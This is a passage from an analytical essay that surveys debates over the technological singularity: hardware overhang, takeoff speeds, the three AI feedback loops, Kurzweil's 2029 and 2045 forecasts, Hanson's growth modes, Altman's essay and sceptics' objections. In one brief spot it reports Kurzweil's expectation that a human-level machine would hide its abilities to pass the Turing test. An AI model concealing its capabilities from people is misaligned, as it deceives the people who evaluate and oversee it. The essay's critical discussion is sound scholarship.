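Machines can also be copied. Salamon (2011), then at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that only the first AI requires research and the rest are copies. Making more would be profitable as long as each new copy earned more than the computing power to run it cost. A country that wants more human scientists has to wait decades for them to grow up.

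The number of copies depends on how much computing power is available. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, start from the common argument that cheap hardware as powerful as a brain will lead to human-level AI within a couple of decades. Critics reply that nobody may know how to write the software. In that case, Sandberg explained in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a post on the blog aleph.se, the hardware would keep improving in the meantime. If its power doubles every two years, and the software arrives twenty years after people could first afford a machine able to run it, the money that would have bought that machine would pay for about a thousand copies straight away. AI Impacts calls this kind of situation a "hardware overhang" in its article *Hardware overhang*.

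If the software arrived early, running a single human-level AI would take nearly all the computing power its makers could afford, so the intelligence explosion could at first go no faster than hardware improved. Shulman and Sandberg therefore expected an early singularity to be gradual and a late one to be sudden.

Part of their reasoning weakens this conclusion. They thought software might be slow to arrive because research has to be done in sequence, so 10,000 people working for a year probably could not beat 1,000 people working for ten. But then a thousand copies of an AI researcher would not help very much either, and the spare hardware would be useful mainly for making a few of them faster or more capable. The contrast between early and late arrival is also less sharp with modern AI. Training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so even developers who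 used the largest computers they could afford can run many copies as soon as training ends.

### Fast and slow versions

According to Thorstad, Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it takes months or years, and thinks one or the other is highly likely. Bostrom takes the speed of progress to be the design effort going into AI divided by the difficulty of improving it further. In a fast takeoff, the machines supply more and more of the effort while the difficulty stays low. The singularity would then be an event in the everyday sense, which people could later date to a particular week.

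Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, accept the basic argument but think a takeoff within days is now very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a new leading model takes about three months. They add that the latest language models were arguably already at human level by the standards of the earlier debate, and superintelligence had not followed.

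In slower versions, the event is a period in which machines replace people as the main source of progress in AI. Davidson and colleagues suggest that this period begins when adding 1 percent more AI researchers speeds up progress a tenth as much as adding 1 percent more human ones, and ends when it speeds up progress nine-tenths as much. They admit that these thresholds are arbitrary, and think the period could last from months to decades. People living through it might not notice a break, although the world might be very different by the end.

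### Three feedback loops

Good treated machines designing machines as one activity, while Davidson and colleagues divide it into three loops, each with its own delays.

In the software loop, AI systems find better training methods, produce better training data and get more out of finished models. The new systems then do the same work better. The main delay is the few months it takes to train a model, and some improvements do not require a new one. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies. Factories have to adopt each new technology and then produce enough of the new chips to matter, which takes many months. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so there are more chips as well as better ones. Building a new factory takes years.

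Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, then chip design, and then work that requires robots. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies already have the data and staff to automate it. Chip designers work at other companies and often pass on their skills from master to apprentice, which leaves less for an AI to learn from. Robotics has advanced relatively slowly compared with other parts of AI.

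Software alone might be enough for an explosion, because better software makes existing chips more productive and the next round of research can start without anything being built. Progress speeds up if doubling the research effort more than doubles what the software can get out of the same chips, since the next doubling then has more than twice as much effort behind it. This is a much better answer to Thorstad than the example of Turing, because it takes into account that ideas get harder to find. It depends on whether the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to compensate, which people can try to measure. Davidson and colleagues used the record of efficiency gains in AI to estimate a chance of about 50 percent that the software loop could keep accelerating by itself, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

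If it could not, the other two loops might still produce a slower explosion. Davidson and colleagues describe a gradual scenario, in which progress begins at roughly the pace of the early 2020s and becomes extremely fast only after robots have expanded the whole chip industry. In their rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI is good enough to shorten the delays in making chips. In their bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold, then slows down until the chip industry catches up. This would produce two bursts of progress, possibly years apart, and people could reasonably disagree about which was the singularity.

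## The long-curve view: a stage in accelerating change

Kurzweil expects a new kind of machine to continue the course history has followed since life began, whereas Vinge and Good thought it would break from that course. Kurzweil thinks change has been speeding up for billions of years, and that the singularity is the part of the curve where it becomes too fast for ordinary people to follow. Because a curve can be extended into the future, people who hold this view are more willing than Vinge to give dates and to describe what comes afterwards. Hanson also starts from the long record, but he finds steady growth interrupted by a few large jumps.

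### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolution, whether biological or technological, uses what it has already produced to make the next thing. For example, engineers design new computers using existing ones, so better computers lead to faster design. This feedback makes progress exponential. As computing gets cheaper, the industry also grows and spends more on research, and this second feedback raises the growth rate itself.

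Kurzweil turns this into a small model in which the computing power that a dollar buys is proportional to what people know about building computers. That knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power per dollar multiplied by the money spent. If spending stays the same, power per dollar grows exponentially, and if spending grows exponentially, power per dollar grows doubly exponentially. (The essay prints a slightly different solution, apparently by mistake, but the equations do lead to a double exponential.) Kurzweil fitted such a curve to 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. On that curve, the power that $1,000 buys was doubling about every four years in 1900 and every fifteen months in 2000, and would double every eight months in 2045.

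Such a curve has no singular point. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this kind of growth important but neglected. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, writes that growth rates will stay finite, with "no discontinuity, no rupture", although the change will look like a break to people with today's minds. In the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he calls the word "singularity" a metaphor for our inability to understand such a radical shift at our current level of intelligence.

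Kurzweil extends the law of accelerating returns from computers to the history of the universe, which he divides into six epochs, each building on the previous one's ways of processing information. The first four are those of atoms and molecules, DNA, brains, and technology. He predicts that human minds will merge with their technology in the fifth, when the singularity begins, and that intelligence will spread through the universe in the sixth. To show that change has been accelerating throughout, he plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web and finds that the gaps between them shrink steadily, although critics object to his choice of milestones.

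He also estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (He seems to have credited each decade with the rate reached at its end. A continuous sum gives about 15,000 years.) The bigger problem is that nobody knows how to measure a year's worth of progress in general. The law is much better supported for computing, where anyone can check how many calculations a dollar buys, than for history as a whole.

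### How one technology takes over from another

Exponential growth usually stops, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run out of food or space. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology also follows an S-curve, in which growth speeds up and then levels off. But he argues that as one method approaches its limit, engineers switch to another, which starts its own S-curve, so the overall trend continues.

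Computing is Kurzweil's main example. The machines that processed the 1890 United States census were electromechanical. Relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits followed, and computing power per dollar kept rising through all four changes. Moore's law describes only the last of these technologies. In 2001 Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

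The trend has continued through four changes of device, which is good evidence that it does not depend on any one device but weaker evidence that there will always be another. Kurzweil expects another because each stage provides better tools for finding the next, and because inventors in a changing market keep trying new ideas. Better tools and new ideas make the search more effective, but physics determines whether there is anything to find. Kurzweil accepts that physics sets a final limit, though he thinks computers will not approach it in this century.

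So far the growth has continued, but the extra acceleration has not appeared. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, a doubling every sixteen months. His 2001 formula gives an increase of about 220,000 times over the same period. The actual increase fits an ordinary exponential, with slower growth than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001.

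### How Kurzweil gets 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, combines a hardware forecast with a software forecast. To estimate the computing power needed, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. This gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second for one brain, though by 2005 he was using 10¹⁶. He expected supercomputers to reach that level around 2010 and a $1,000 computer to reach it around 2020. The estimate does not have to be very accurate, because even if the brain did a thousand times as much work, ten more doublings of computing power would make up the difference.

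He expected the software to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, so he thought researchers would have good models of all the brain's regions by the mid-2020s. He predicted that a few years later a computer would pass the Turing test by holding a written conversation that nobody could tell from a human's. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) points out that Kurzweil argues software will develop fast but never estimates how many years this will take. Sharper brain scans also do not necessarily bring a proportionate gain in understanding the brain.

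By 2024 he was citing large language models as encouraging steps towards 2029, and he credited recent AI breakthroughs to new algorithms and large amounts of data. Those models were not made by copying the brain region by region, so if the date proves right, it will be partly for a different reason from the one he gave. He also expects that a machine that passes the test will be far better than the best humans in most fields and will have to hide this, because solving any mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine.

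For 2045, Kurzweil compares computers with everybody's brains together. AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation roughly as follows:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations a second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second, and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing. Each year's new computers will therefore perform at least 10²⁶, as much as all human brains.
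3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. At the same level of spending, each year's new computers will perform 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all human brains.

Kurzweil decided that the early 2030s would not count as the singularity because intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough, but that a billionfold expansion would count. AI Impacts objects that this threshold looks arbitrary. If machines as powerful as all of humanity were disruptive, the singularity would come in the 2030s. If they were not, it is unclear why machines a billion times more powerful would be.

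The step from the early 2030s to the mid-2040s also requires very fast growth. A billionfold increase is thirty doublings, so the computing power that $1,000 buys would have to double about every six months. At the sixteen-month pace of the past two decades, thirty doublings would take forty years and end in the 2070s.

Kurzweil describes the 2045 singularity in other ways too. In the questions and answers on the website for *The Singularity Is Near*, he says it comes when technical progress is too fast for people with unenhanced minds to follow. In 2024 he described it as the point at which people have extended their minds many millions of times by connecting their brains to computers. These conditions need not be met at the same time. Companies could build all the hardware without anyone connecting a brain to it, and progress could become too fast for people to follow long before the hardware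 reached a billion times human capacity.

### What Kurzweil expects afterwards

When Kurzweil finished his first book in the 1980s, he found it hard to imagine what would follow the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. By 2001 he had changed his mind. He compares the problem to black holes, which physicists can reason about without having been inside one. The comparison makes forecasting seem easier than it is, because physicists had a well-tested theory of gravity and there is no equivalent theory of superhuman minds.

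In his 2005 account, people live as long as they want after the singularity, and the differences between human and machine, and between physical and virtual reality, are no longer clear. By 2100 the nonbiological part of human intelligence is trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. People can choose to stay unenhanced. In the 2001 essay, the superhuman minds appear to these people as "transcendent servants" and meet their needs using a trivial part of their own abilities.

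Nearly all of this assumes that the new minds will grow out of human ones and carry on human civilisation. A forecaster can then start from what people already want, such as health and long life, and imagine them getting more of it. Human wishes would be little help in predicting what machines that developed separately will do. Kurzweil warned in 2005 that the singularity would also make people better at acting on their destructive impulses, and in 2024 that failure to meet the challenges would put human survival in question. In the later book he also admits that nobody can say with confidence what life will be like after the singularity, which is closer to Vinge's view than his earlier books were.

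Some of the predictions about the years before 2045 are easier to check. In 2005 Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s and supply machines that could make almost any product from cheap raw materials. In 2024 he wrote of it maturing in the 2030s, but he did not change his date for the singularity. According to Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, Kurzweil now expects that by 2032 science will add at least a year of healthy life for every year a person lives, though scientists are far from convinced.

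### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson has a different picture of the past. He thinks that the economy grows at a steady exponential rate for a very long time and then switches to a much faster one. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted this picture to estimates of world output over two million years. His 2008 article *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, gives the doubling times in round numbers. Dividing each by the next gives the speed-up, and applying the same speed-ups once more gives a forecast:

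| Economy | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 900 years | 278 |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 |
| Next, with the smaller speed-up | 3 months | 60 |
| Next, with the larger speed-up | 3 weeks | 278 |

An economy that doubled every three months would grow sixteenfold in a year, and one that doubled every three weeks would grow several hundred thousandfold. The magazine article gives a doubling time of a week to a month, which is shorter than its own figures imply. Hanson's earlier paper forecast about two weeks, but it used a doubling time of 6.3 years for industry, on the theory that the world was only halfway through the change from farming.

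The calculation uses only two past speed-ups, too few to show whether a typical speed-up exists, and one of them depends on rough guesses about the Stone Age population. It also assumes that farming and industry are the right comparison for the next speed-up, which is disputable. The second speed-up was smaller than the first. If the third shrank in the same proportion, growth would speed up by a factor of about 13 and the economy would double every fourteen months. Someone using the method in 1700, with only the farming speed-up as a guide, would have forecast an economy that doubled every three years or so. That forecast would have correctly predicted much faster growth, but its rate would have been wrong by a factor of five.

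History also may not divide into separate modes. Holden Karnofsky notes in Cold Takes' *a note on historical economic growth* that the fast growth of the last two centuries could equally have come from continuous acceleration. Hanson compared his model with a hyperbola, the simplest form of continuous acceleration. The hyperbola missed the data by 10 percent on average and went to infinity in 2004, while his own model missed by less than 2 percent. But his model has several more adjustable parameters, so we would expect it to fit better.

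Hanson suggests that the next jump could come from machines that do most mental work as well as people. An improvement in one industry does little for the whole economy, because each industry is only a small part of it. Human labour is a much larger part, with wages making up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. If machines could do most mental work, a company could produce new workers as fast as it could build computers, and they would keep getting cheaper. Hanson thinks the most likely way to get such machines is to copy human brains into software. They would not have to be more intelligent than people, so the jump could happen without the greater-than-human minds that Vinge considered essential.

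On this view, the singularity would be a kind of event that has happened before. Hanson says that the change to farming and the Industrial Revolution both deserve the name. Each took much less time than the previous economy took to double. The Industrial Revolution, for example, took a few centuries, while the farming economy took 900 years to double. A third event of the same kind would take less than fifteen years. It would be shocking to live through, but people could study it with ordinary economics, as they study the first two. Hanson is less certain that such a change will come than the article suggests. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he complained that the article's opening was too bold and that his last draft had said only that the change "may" come.

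### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, describes a much calmer transition. In *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), an essay published that June, he writes that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", but that life still seems normal. Robots do not walk the streets, people still die of disease, and most people do not talk to AI all day. Yet he says that OpenAI and others have built systems that are smarter than people in many ways and make people much more productive. He thinks the least likely part of the work, the scientific discoveries behind those systems, is already done.

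Altman does not expect a single tipping point. An exponential curve looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but it is one smooth curve. People are amazed by each new ability, then get used to it and expect the next. In *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*, McKay sums this up as a singularity that arrives almost imperceptibly while daily life goes on. Altman made further statements about its arrival in 2026.

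Altman is right about the shape of the curve. An exponential has no bend at any particular place, and anyone can make one appear anywhere by changing the scale of the graph. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was just reaching the "knee of the curve", and in 2024 that the steep part had begun in the early 2020s. But the lack of a bend also weakens Altman's announcement that we had passed the horizon by 2025. If every point on the curve looks much the same to the people living through it, he would need other evidence to show that this happened by 2025 and not in 1995 or 2040.

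A smooth transition is not necessarily safe either, because people can get used to a change that is gradually taking away their control. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found much to like in the essay but thought it was meant to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

### Whether a point on a smooth curve can be an event

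The singularity could be more than an arbitrary point on the curve, even if the curve never bends. The best argument for this is that steady growth can take people past a threshold. In Kurzweil's parable, a man owns a lake where the lily pads double every few days. They cover less than 1 percent of the water when he goes on holiday. Seven doublings later they cover all of it and his fish are dead, though the pads doubled at the same rate throughout.

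One possible threshold is how fast people can learn. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil says, it will be about 23 times as high in 2045 as it was in 2000. A four-year degree would then span about as much change as ninety years at the 2000 rate, and much of the course would be out of date before the student finished it. People with enhanced minds might keep up, so some people would experience this event and others would not, much as Brand suggested about the horizon.

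Machine ability could also cross a threshold. Hanson imagines human tasks as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea. The water covers the easy tasks near the shore first, and for a long time each rise floods only a little more land. If much of the remaining land is a plateau, where many jobs need about the same level of ability, a small rise floods nearly all of it once the water reaches that height. The economy then changes abruptly even though machine ability has risen steadily. This is probably the strongest case for an event on a smooth curve because it explains where the abruptness would come from, but it requires the plateau to exist. If jobs differ widely in how hard they are for machines, machines will take them over a few at a time.

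Altman's event horizon metaphor is similar. Someone who fell into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon, but could never get out. Likewise, people might not notice at the time that their society had passed its last chance to change course.

Defining the singularity as the crossing of a threshold lets us treat it as an event, but makes it harder to date. Kurzweil's curve projects how much computing power a dollar will buy, but doesn't show how much is needed to reach a given threshold. The faster computing power grows, the less this uncertainty matters. If computing power doubled every six months, a forecaster who set the threshold too low by a factor of a thousand would date the event only about five years too early. If it doubled every sixteen months, the error would be about thirteen years.

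Even past events of this kind are hard to date. Hanson fitted two versions of his model to figures for world output from before and after the Industrial Revolution. The two versions fit almost equally well, but industrial growth became dominant in 1903 in one and in 2020 in the other.

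## The sceptical view: no such event is coming

Sceptics about the singularity hold different positions, which need different evidence. Some think that machines can never become more intelligent than people. Others expect superhuman machines but doubt that the world would change suddenly. Still others object mainly to the word "singularity".

### Whether machines can outthink people

Fisher and Severini trace the oldest of these denials to John Searle and Colin McGinn, philosophers of mind writing at about the time of Vinge's 1983 column. Searle and McGinn thought nobody understood intelligence or consciousness well enough to build it. On Fisher and Severini's reading, they also suspected that it depends on something found only in living things.

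Searle's best-known argument is that running a program does not give a computer understanding. He compared the computer to someone who knows no Chinese but could give sensible answers in it by following written rules for manipulating the characters. Even if he was right, the answers would still be sensible, and a machine that designed better machines without understanding what it was doing could change human affairs just as much as one that understood.

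A more recent argument is that machines can only learn what people already know. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini cite, wrote in 2024 that when nobody can clearly define a good outcome, AI models have to learn from what people do and so will not do better than people. The argument is still reasonable for work such as management, where results are hard to measure. But it fails where a computer can check the answer, because a program can then try many ideas, keep the ones that work and go beyond its examples. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that works this way, had found a method of multiplying four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969.

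The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was a prominent sceptic who changed his mind. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. Hofstadter still believed that human-level AI was very far off, and in the 2000s he described Kurzweil's ideas as a blend of good sense and nonsense. In a 2023 interview he said that large language models had shaken his beliefs and that machines might soon surpass humans.

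Hofstadter's change of mind is weak evidence, since he is one person and had already misjudged what chess requires, but most results since then support his new view. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, criticised the report. They noted that the instructions ran to thousands of lines, that simple operating systems are common student projects, and that Google did not report checking whether the agents had copied existing code. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can do some kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help. It is now hard to maintain that machines cannot do serious intellectual work, and the better sceptical arguments are about how capable they will become and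 how fast.

### Ceilings

In their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig observe that improvement in any one area of technology tends to follow an S-curve. Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot, made the same point about self-improving machines. He argued that because there are limits to how big and fast computers can be, such a machine would only reach those limits a little sooner than people would have.

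Growth can look unstoppable shortly before it slows. Thorstad cites a hyperbola that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in a 1960 paper. It reaches infinity in 2026, on a date they gave as Friday 13 November. That date has passed, and the world's population is a little over 8 billion.

Modis has made the most sustained case for limits to growth. According to Fisher and Severini, his research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book, but he thinks the growth Kurzweil calls exponential is the middle of an S-curve. He argues that anything that grows under competition has a natural limit, as an animal population does. Kurzweil replied that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

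The height of the ceiling matters at least as much as the timing. Suppose machine ability follows a logistic curve with a ceiling a thousand times above the human level. When machines passed the human level, their ability would still be growing at 99.9 percent of its original rate, and nobody would notice the ceiling until much later. If the ceiling were only one and a half times the human level, growth would have fallen to a third of its original rate by then. Only a low ceiling would prevent the event, and the observation that technologies follow S-curves is no reason to expect a low one.

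A ceiling is also hard to estimate in advance. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at about 72 percent of the population, while warning that the figure was only notional. Use in the United States is now about 92 percent. This should have been an easy case because a percentage cannot exceed 100, whereas technology as a whole has no known maximum.

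Modis also tested Kurzweil's claim of acceleration directly. In a 2021 article he argued that if the exponential trend were real, about five milestones as important as the transistor, nuclear energy or the internet should have occurred in the previous twenty years, but he could find none. Milestones are hard to recognise at the time. Someone drawing up a list in 1950 might well have left out the transistor, which was then three years old. Deep learning made its breakthrough in 2012, within Modis's twenty years, and ChatGPT, which is based on it, came out the year after his article. After AI results like those of 2025 and 2026, deep learning plainly belongs on the list, so Modis was wrong that there had been no milestone. But it is only one of the roughly five that Kurzweil's trend requires.

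### Rising difficulty

The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011 that a "complexity brake" slows science, because the more researchers learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theory they need to learn anything else. They thought human-level software would require a deep understanding of the brain, so the brake would delay it however fast computers became. Kurzweil answered that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because the instructions for growing one fit into the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes when compressed.

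Neither side foresaw that developers would build language models without first understanding how the brain works. The success of these models removes the main reason Allen and Greaves gave for expecting a long delay. Their more general point, that research gets harder as it goes on, has held up much better.

Thorstad, who compared research to fishing, makes that point most carefully. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but considers the claim that they will rapidly rise far beyond it extraordinary and in need of extraordinary evidence. He expects the shortage of easy discoveries, bottlenecks and physical limits to slow the process. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more makes the chips overheat.

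Thorstad's most distinctive argument is that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in ability. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each case, exponential increases in computing power had produced roughly linear gains. The number of transistors in the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

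Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, on which every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade makes linear progress in Elo but exponential progress in its odds of winning. Weather forecasting supports Thorstad's argument better. Small errors in what forecasters know about the atmosphere grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power adds only a few days to a reliable forecast. A superintelligence would face the same difficulty, and perhaps a similar one in predicting what people will do.

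Thorstad also examines why Bostrom expects an explosion. Bostrom's model assumes that machines become easier to improve as they get more intelligent, so intelligence goes to infinity. If the difficulty stayed the same, growth would be exponential, and that can be slow. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Bostrom defends his assumption by supposing that computing capacity doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant research effort. Thorstad replies that the semiconductor industry had to increase its research about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 to keep up the pace of Moore's law.

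This is a good objection to Bostrom's use of the evidence, but the same history partly supports the believers' case. While the research became eighteen times harder, the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold, because companies kept paying for more research. Rising difficulty stops progress only when effort fails to keep up, and effort is more likely to keep up if companies can copy machine researchers cheaply.

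### Slow spread

AI could also improve very quickly while daily life changes slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI with electricity and expect its effects to be profound but to take decades.

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides based on the essay, divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages: researchers invent a method, such as the large language model; companies turn it into products, such as a code editor; individuals begin to use them; and organisations and laws adapt. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had also rearranged the whole building and retrained the workers.

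Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. Better AI would not reform the institutions responsible. In law and in scientific research, they think competition may cancel out the gains, as when both sides in a lawsuit produce more documents.

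They also distinguish between making a tool available and getting people to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

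The first of these figures supports their case less than it seems to. As the guide reports, use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A better product was enough to change people's habits without years of adjustment. The comparison with factories may also become less accurate as AI improves. An electric motor replaced only a source of power, so people had to reorganise the work around it. A machine that could do a whole office job might fit into the existing organisation much as a new employee does.

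One forecaster's record supports Narayanan and Kapoor better. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published predictions for the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor consider his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but his predictions about society mostly got even the direction of change wrong, as he has conceded. If the social effects followed directly from the technology, someone who predicted the technology so well should have predicted the effects better.

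In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay, they deny that any threshold of ability will have sudden effects. If a company announced that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, they think businesses and governments would have no reason to do anything differently. Their view allows for very capable machines, though they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

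The blogger Scott Alexander, another author of *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so it would be strange if they were already near the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability includes the tools people use, and that most of the remaining error in such forecasts comes from events nobody could foresee. Their prediction can be tested, but their general theory is harder to test because it implies slow change whether or not AI improves quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should affect anyone's opinion of the theory. Evidence against it would have to come from how people use AI and what happens to the economy.

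The two have since described when the theory might fail. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, where the systems help build more capable successors. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and his post about the talk gives self-improvement as an example. He added that the possibility did not worry him much. AI companies are an awkward case for the theory because a company that automates its own research both makes and uses the tool. It does not have to wait for hospitals or courts to adapt, so AI ability could rise suddenly inside a few companies even if everyone else took decades to use it.

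Harm can also spread faster than benefits. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about slow effects on jobs but found them too relaxed about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adapt, but argued that societies should prepare their defences instead of restricting the technology. Slow adoption is therefore a reason to expect gradual economic change, but it offers little protection against a few people who want to do damage.

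### Inevitability and choice

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, has long objected to the idea that technology creates itself. People decide what to build and who profits from it, and he thinks talk of a coming singularity makes those decisions look like facts of nature. The political scientists Fisher and Severini develop this criticism in detail.

One classification divides the debate into "transformationalists" and sceptics, each with a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, consider a radical transformation inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, consider it likely. Weak sceptics, such as Modis, make long-term predictions about technology but use a different curve from the transformationalists. Strong sceptics reject such predictions or refuse to rely on them. Acemoglu, for instance, limited his estimate of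 AI's economic effects to ten years.

Fisher and Severini argue that technical expertise cannot settle the dispute, because everyone in it has to take a position on three questions:

- Is intelligence possible outside biology, and could people recognise it?
- How far back should forecasters look for patterns, and how far ahead can they extend them?
- Will growth be exponential, steady or stagnant?

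Whether a singularity occurs may depend on a race between innovations and bottlenecks. If bottlenecks multiply faster, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress continues steadily. If innovations multiply faster, each one makes the next easier and a singularity follows.

Strong assumptions can pass into work that looks cautious. Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts, but many of those experts had probably absorbed the same ideas. In the survey he ran with Vincent Müller, only 31 percent of the people invited replied, and about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised.

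They worry most that belief in an inevitable event helps to cause it, by adding to the competitive pressure that Vinge described. If AGI becomes inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. They want historians, philosophers and political theorists to join the debate, and think that admitting how uncertain the forecasts are would leave governments more room to act.

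Two of Fisher and Severini's claims go too far. They say that the answers to their three questions are not open to scientific proof, yet they cite economists' measurements of whether research is getting harder. They also say that a believer in the singularity must assume exponential progress in technology over the long run. Kurzweil does assume this, but Good's argument requires only that machines become good enough at designing machines.

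A self-fulfilling belief can also be true. A bank may fail because its customers expect it to, and explaining this to each of them will not save it, since each still does better by withdrawing early. Deposit insurance works because it changes what customers gain by withdrawing early. Similarly, pointing out that the AI race consists of human choices does not stop it, but does suggest looking for agreements that would change the incentives. Anyone who predicts the singularity should therefore say what they assume governments will do.

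### The religious comparison

In a 2011 review of Kurzweil in *The New York Review of Books*, the philosopher John Gray compared the singularity to apocalyptic myths in which a world-changing event is about to interrupt history. The comparison is easy to make because Kurzweil, as Fisher and Severini point out, calls the singularity our "destiny" and describes the spread of order through the universe as the purpose of technological change. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Fisher and Severini also mention the writer Megan O'Gieblyn, who found similar ideas in the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

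Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, compare speculative writing about AGI to alchemy. They complain that speculative writers treat AGI as a universal solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only pure progress. The complaint is partly about style, but it also identifies a missing step, since these writers should explain how the institutions would give way.

An idea's origins do not show whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the theory because it resembled the creation story. Astronomers accepted it after they found the radiation that a hot, dense beginning would have left behind. The singularity's resemblance to religion is a good reason to watch for wishful thinking, especially when a forecaster hopes to live for ever and predicts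 a date they could live to see. The comparison with religion is a stronger objection to Kurzweil's story of a universe with a purpose than to Good's argument, which contains no such story. A critic of Good has to find a faulty step in his argument.

The religious associations are a better reason to avoid the word. The software engineer Grady Booch has said that the word is too imprecise, and carries too much emotional and historical baggage, for rational discussion. "Normal technology" has a similar problem. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, agrees that AI spreads slowly in fields where safety matters but argues that it may change what it means to be human more than any earlier invention. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to an interview in which Narayanan describes chief executives leaving most of their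 big decisions to AI in the not-too-distant future. Many people would call that a singularity if it happened in a year. Narayanan calls it normal because he expects it to happen gradually, so the choice of name here depends mostly on speed.

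## Whether feedback in AI research leads to a singular point in time

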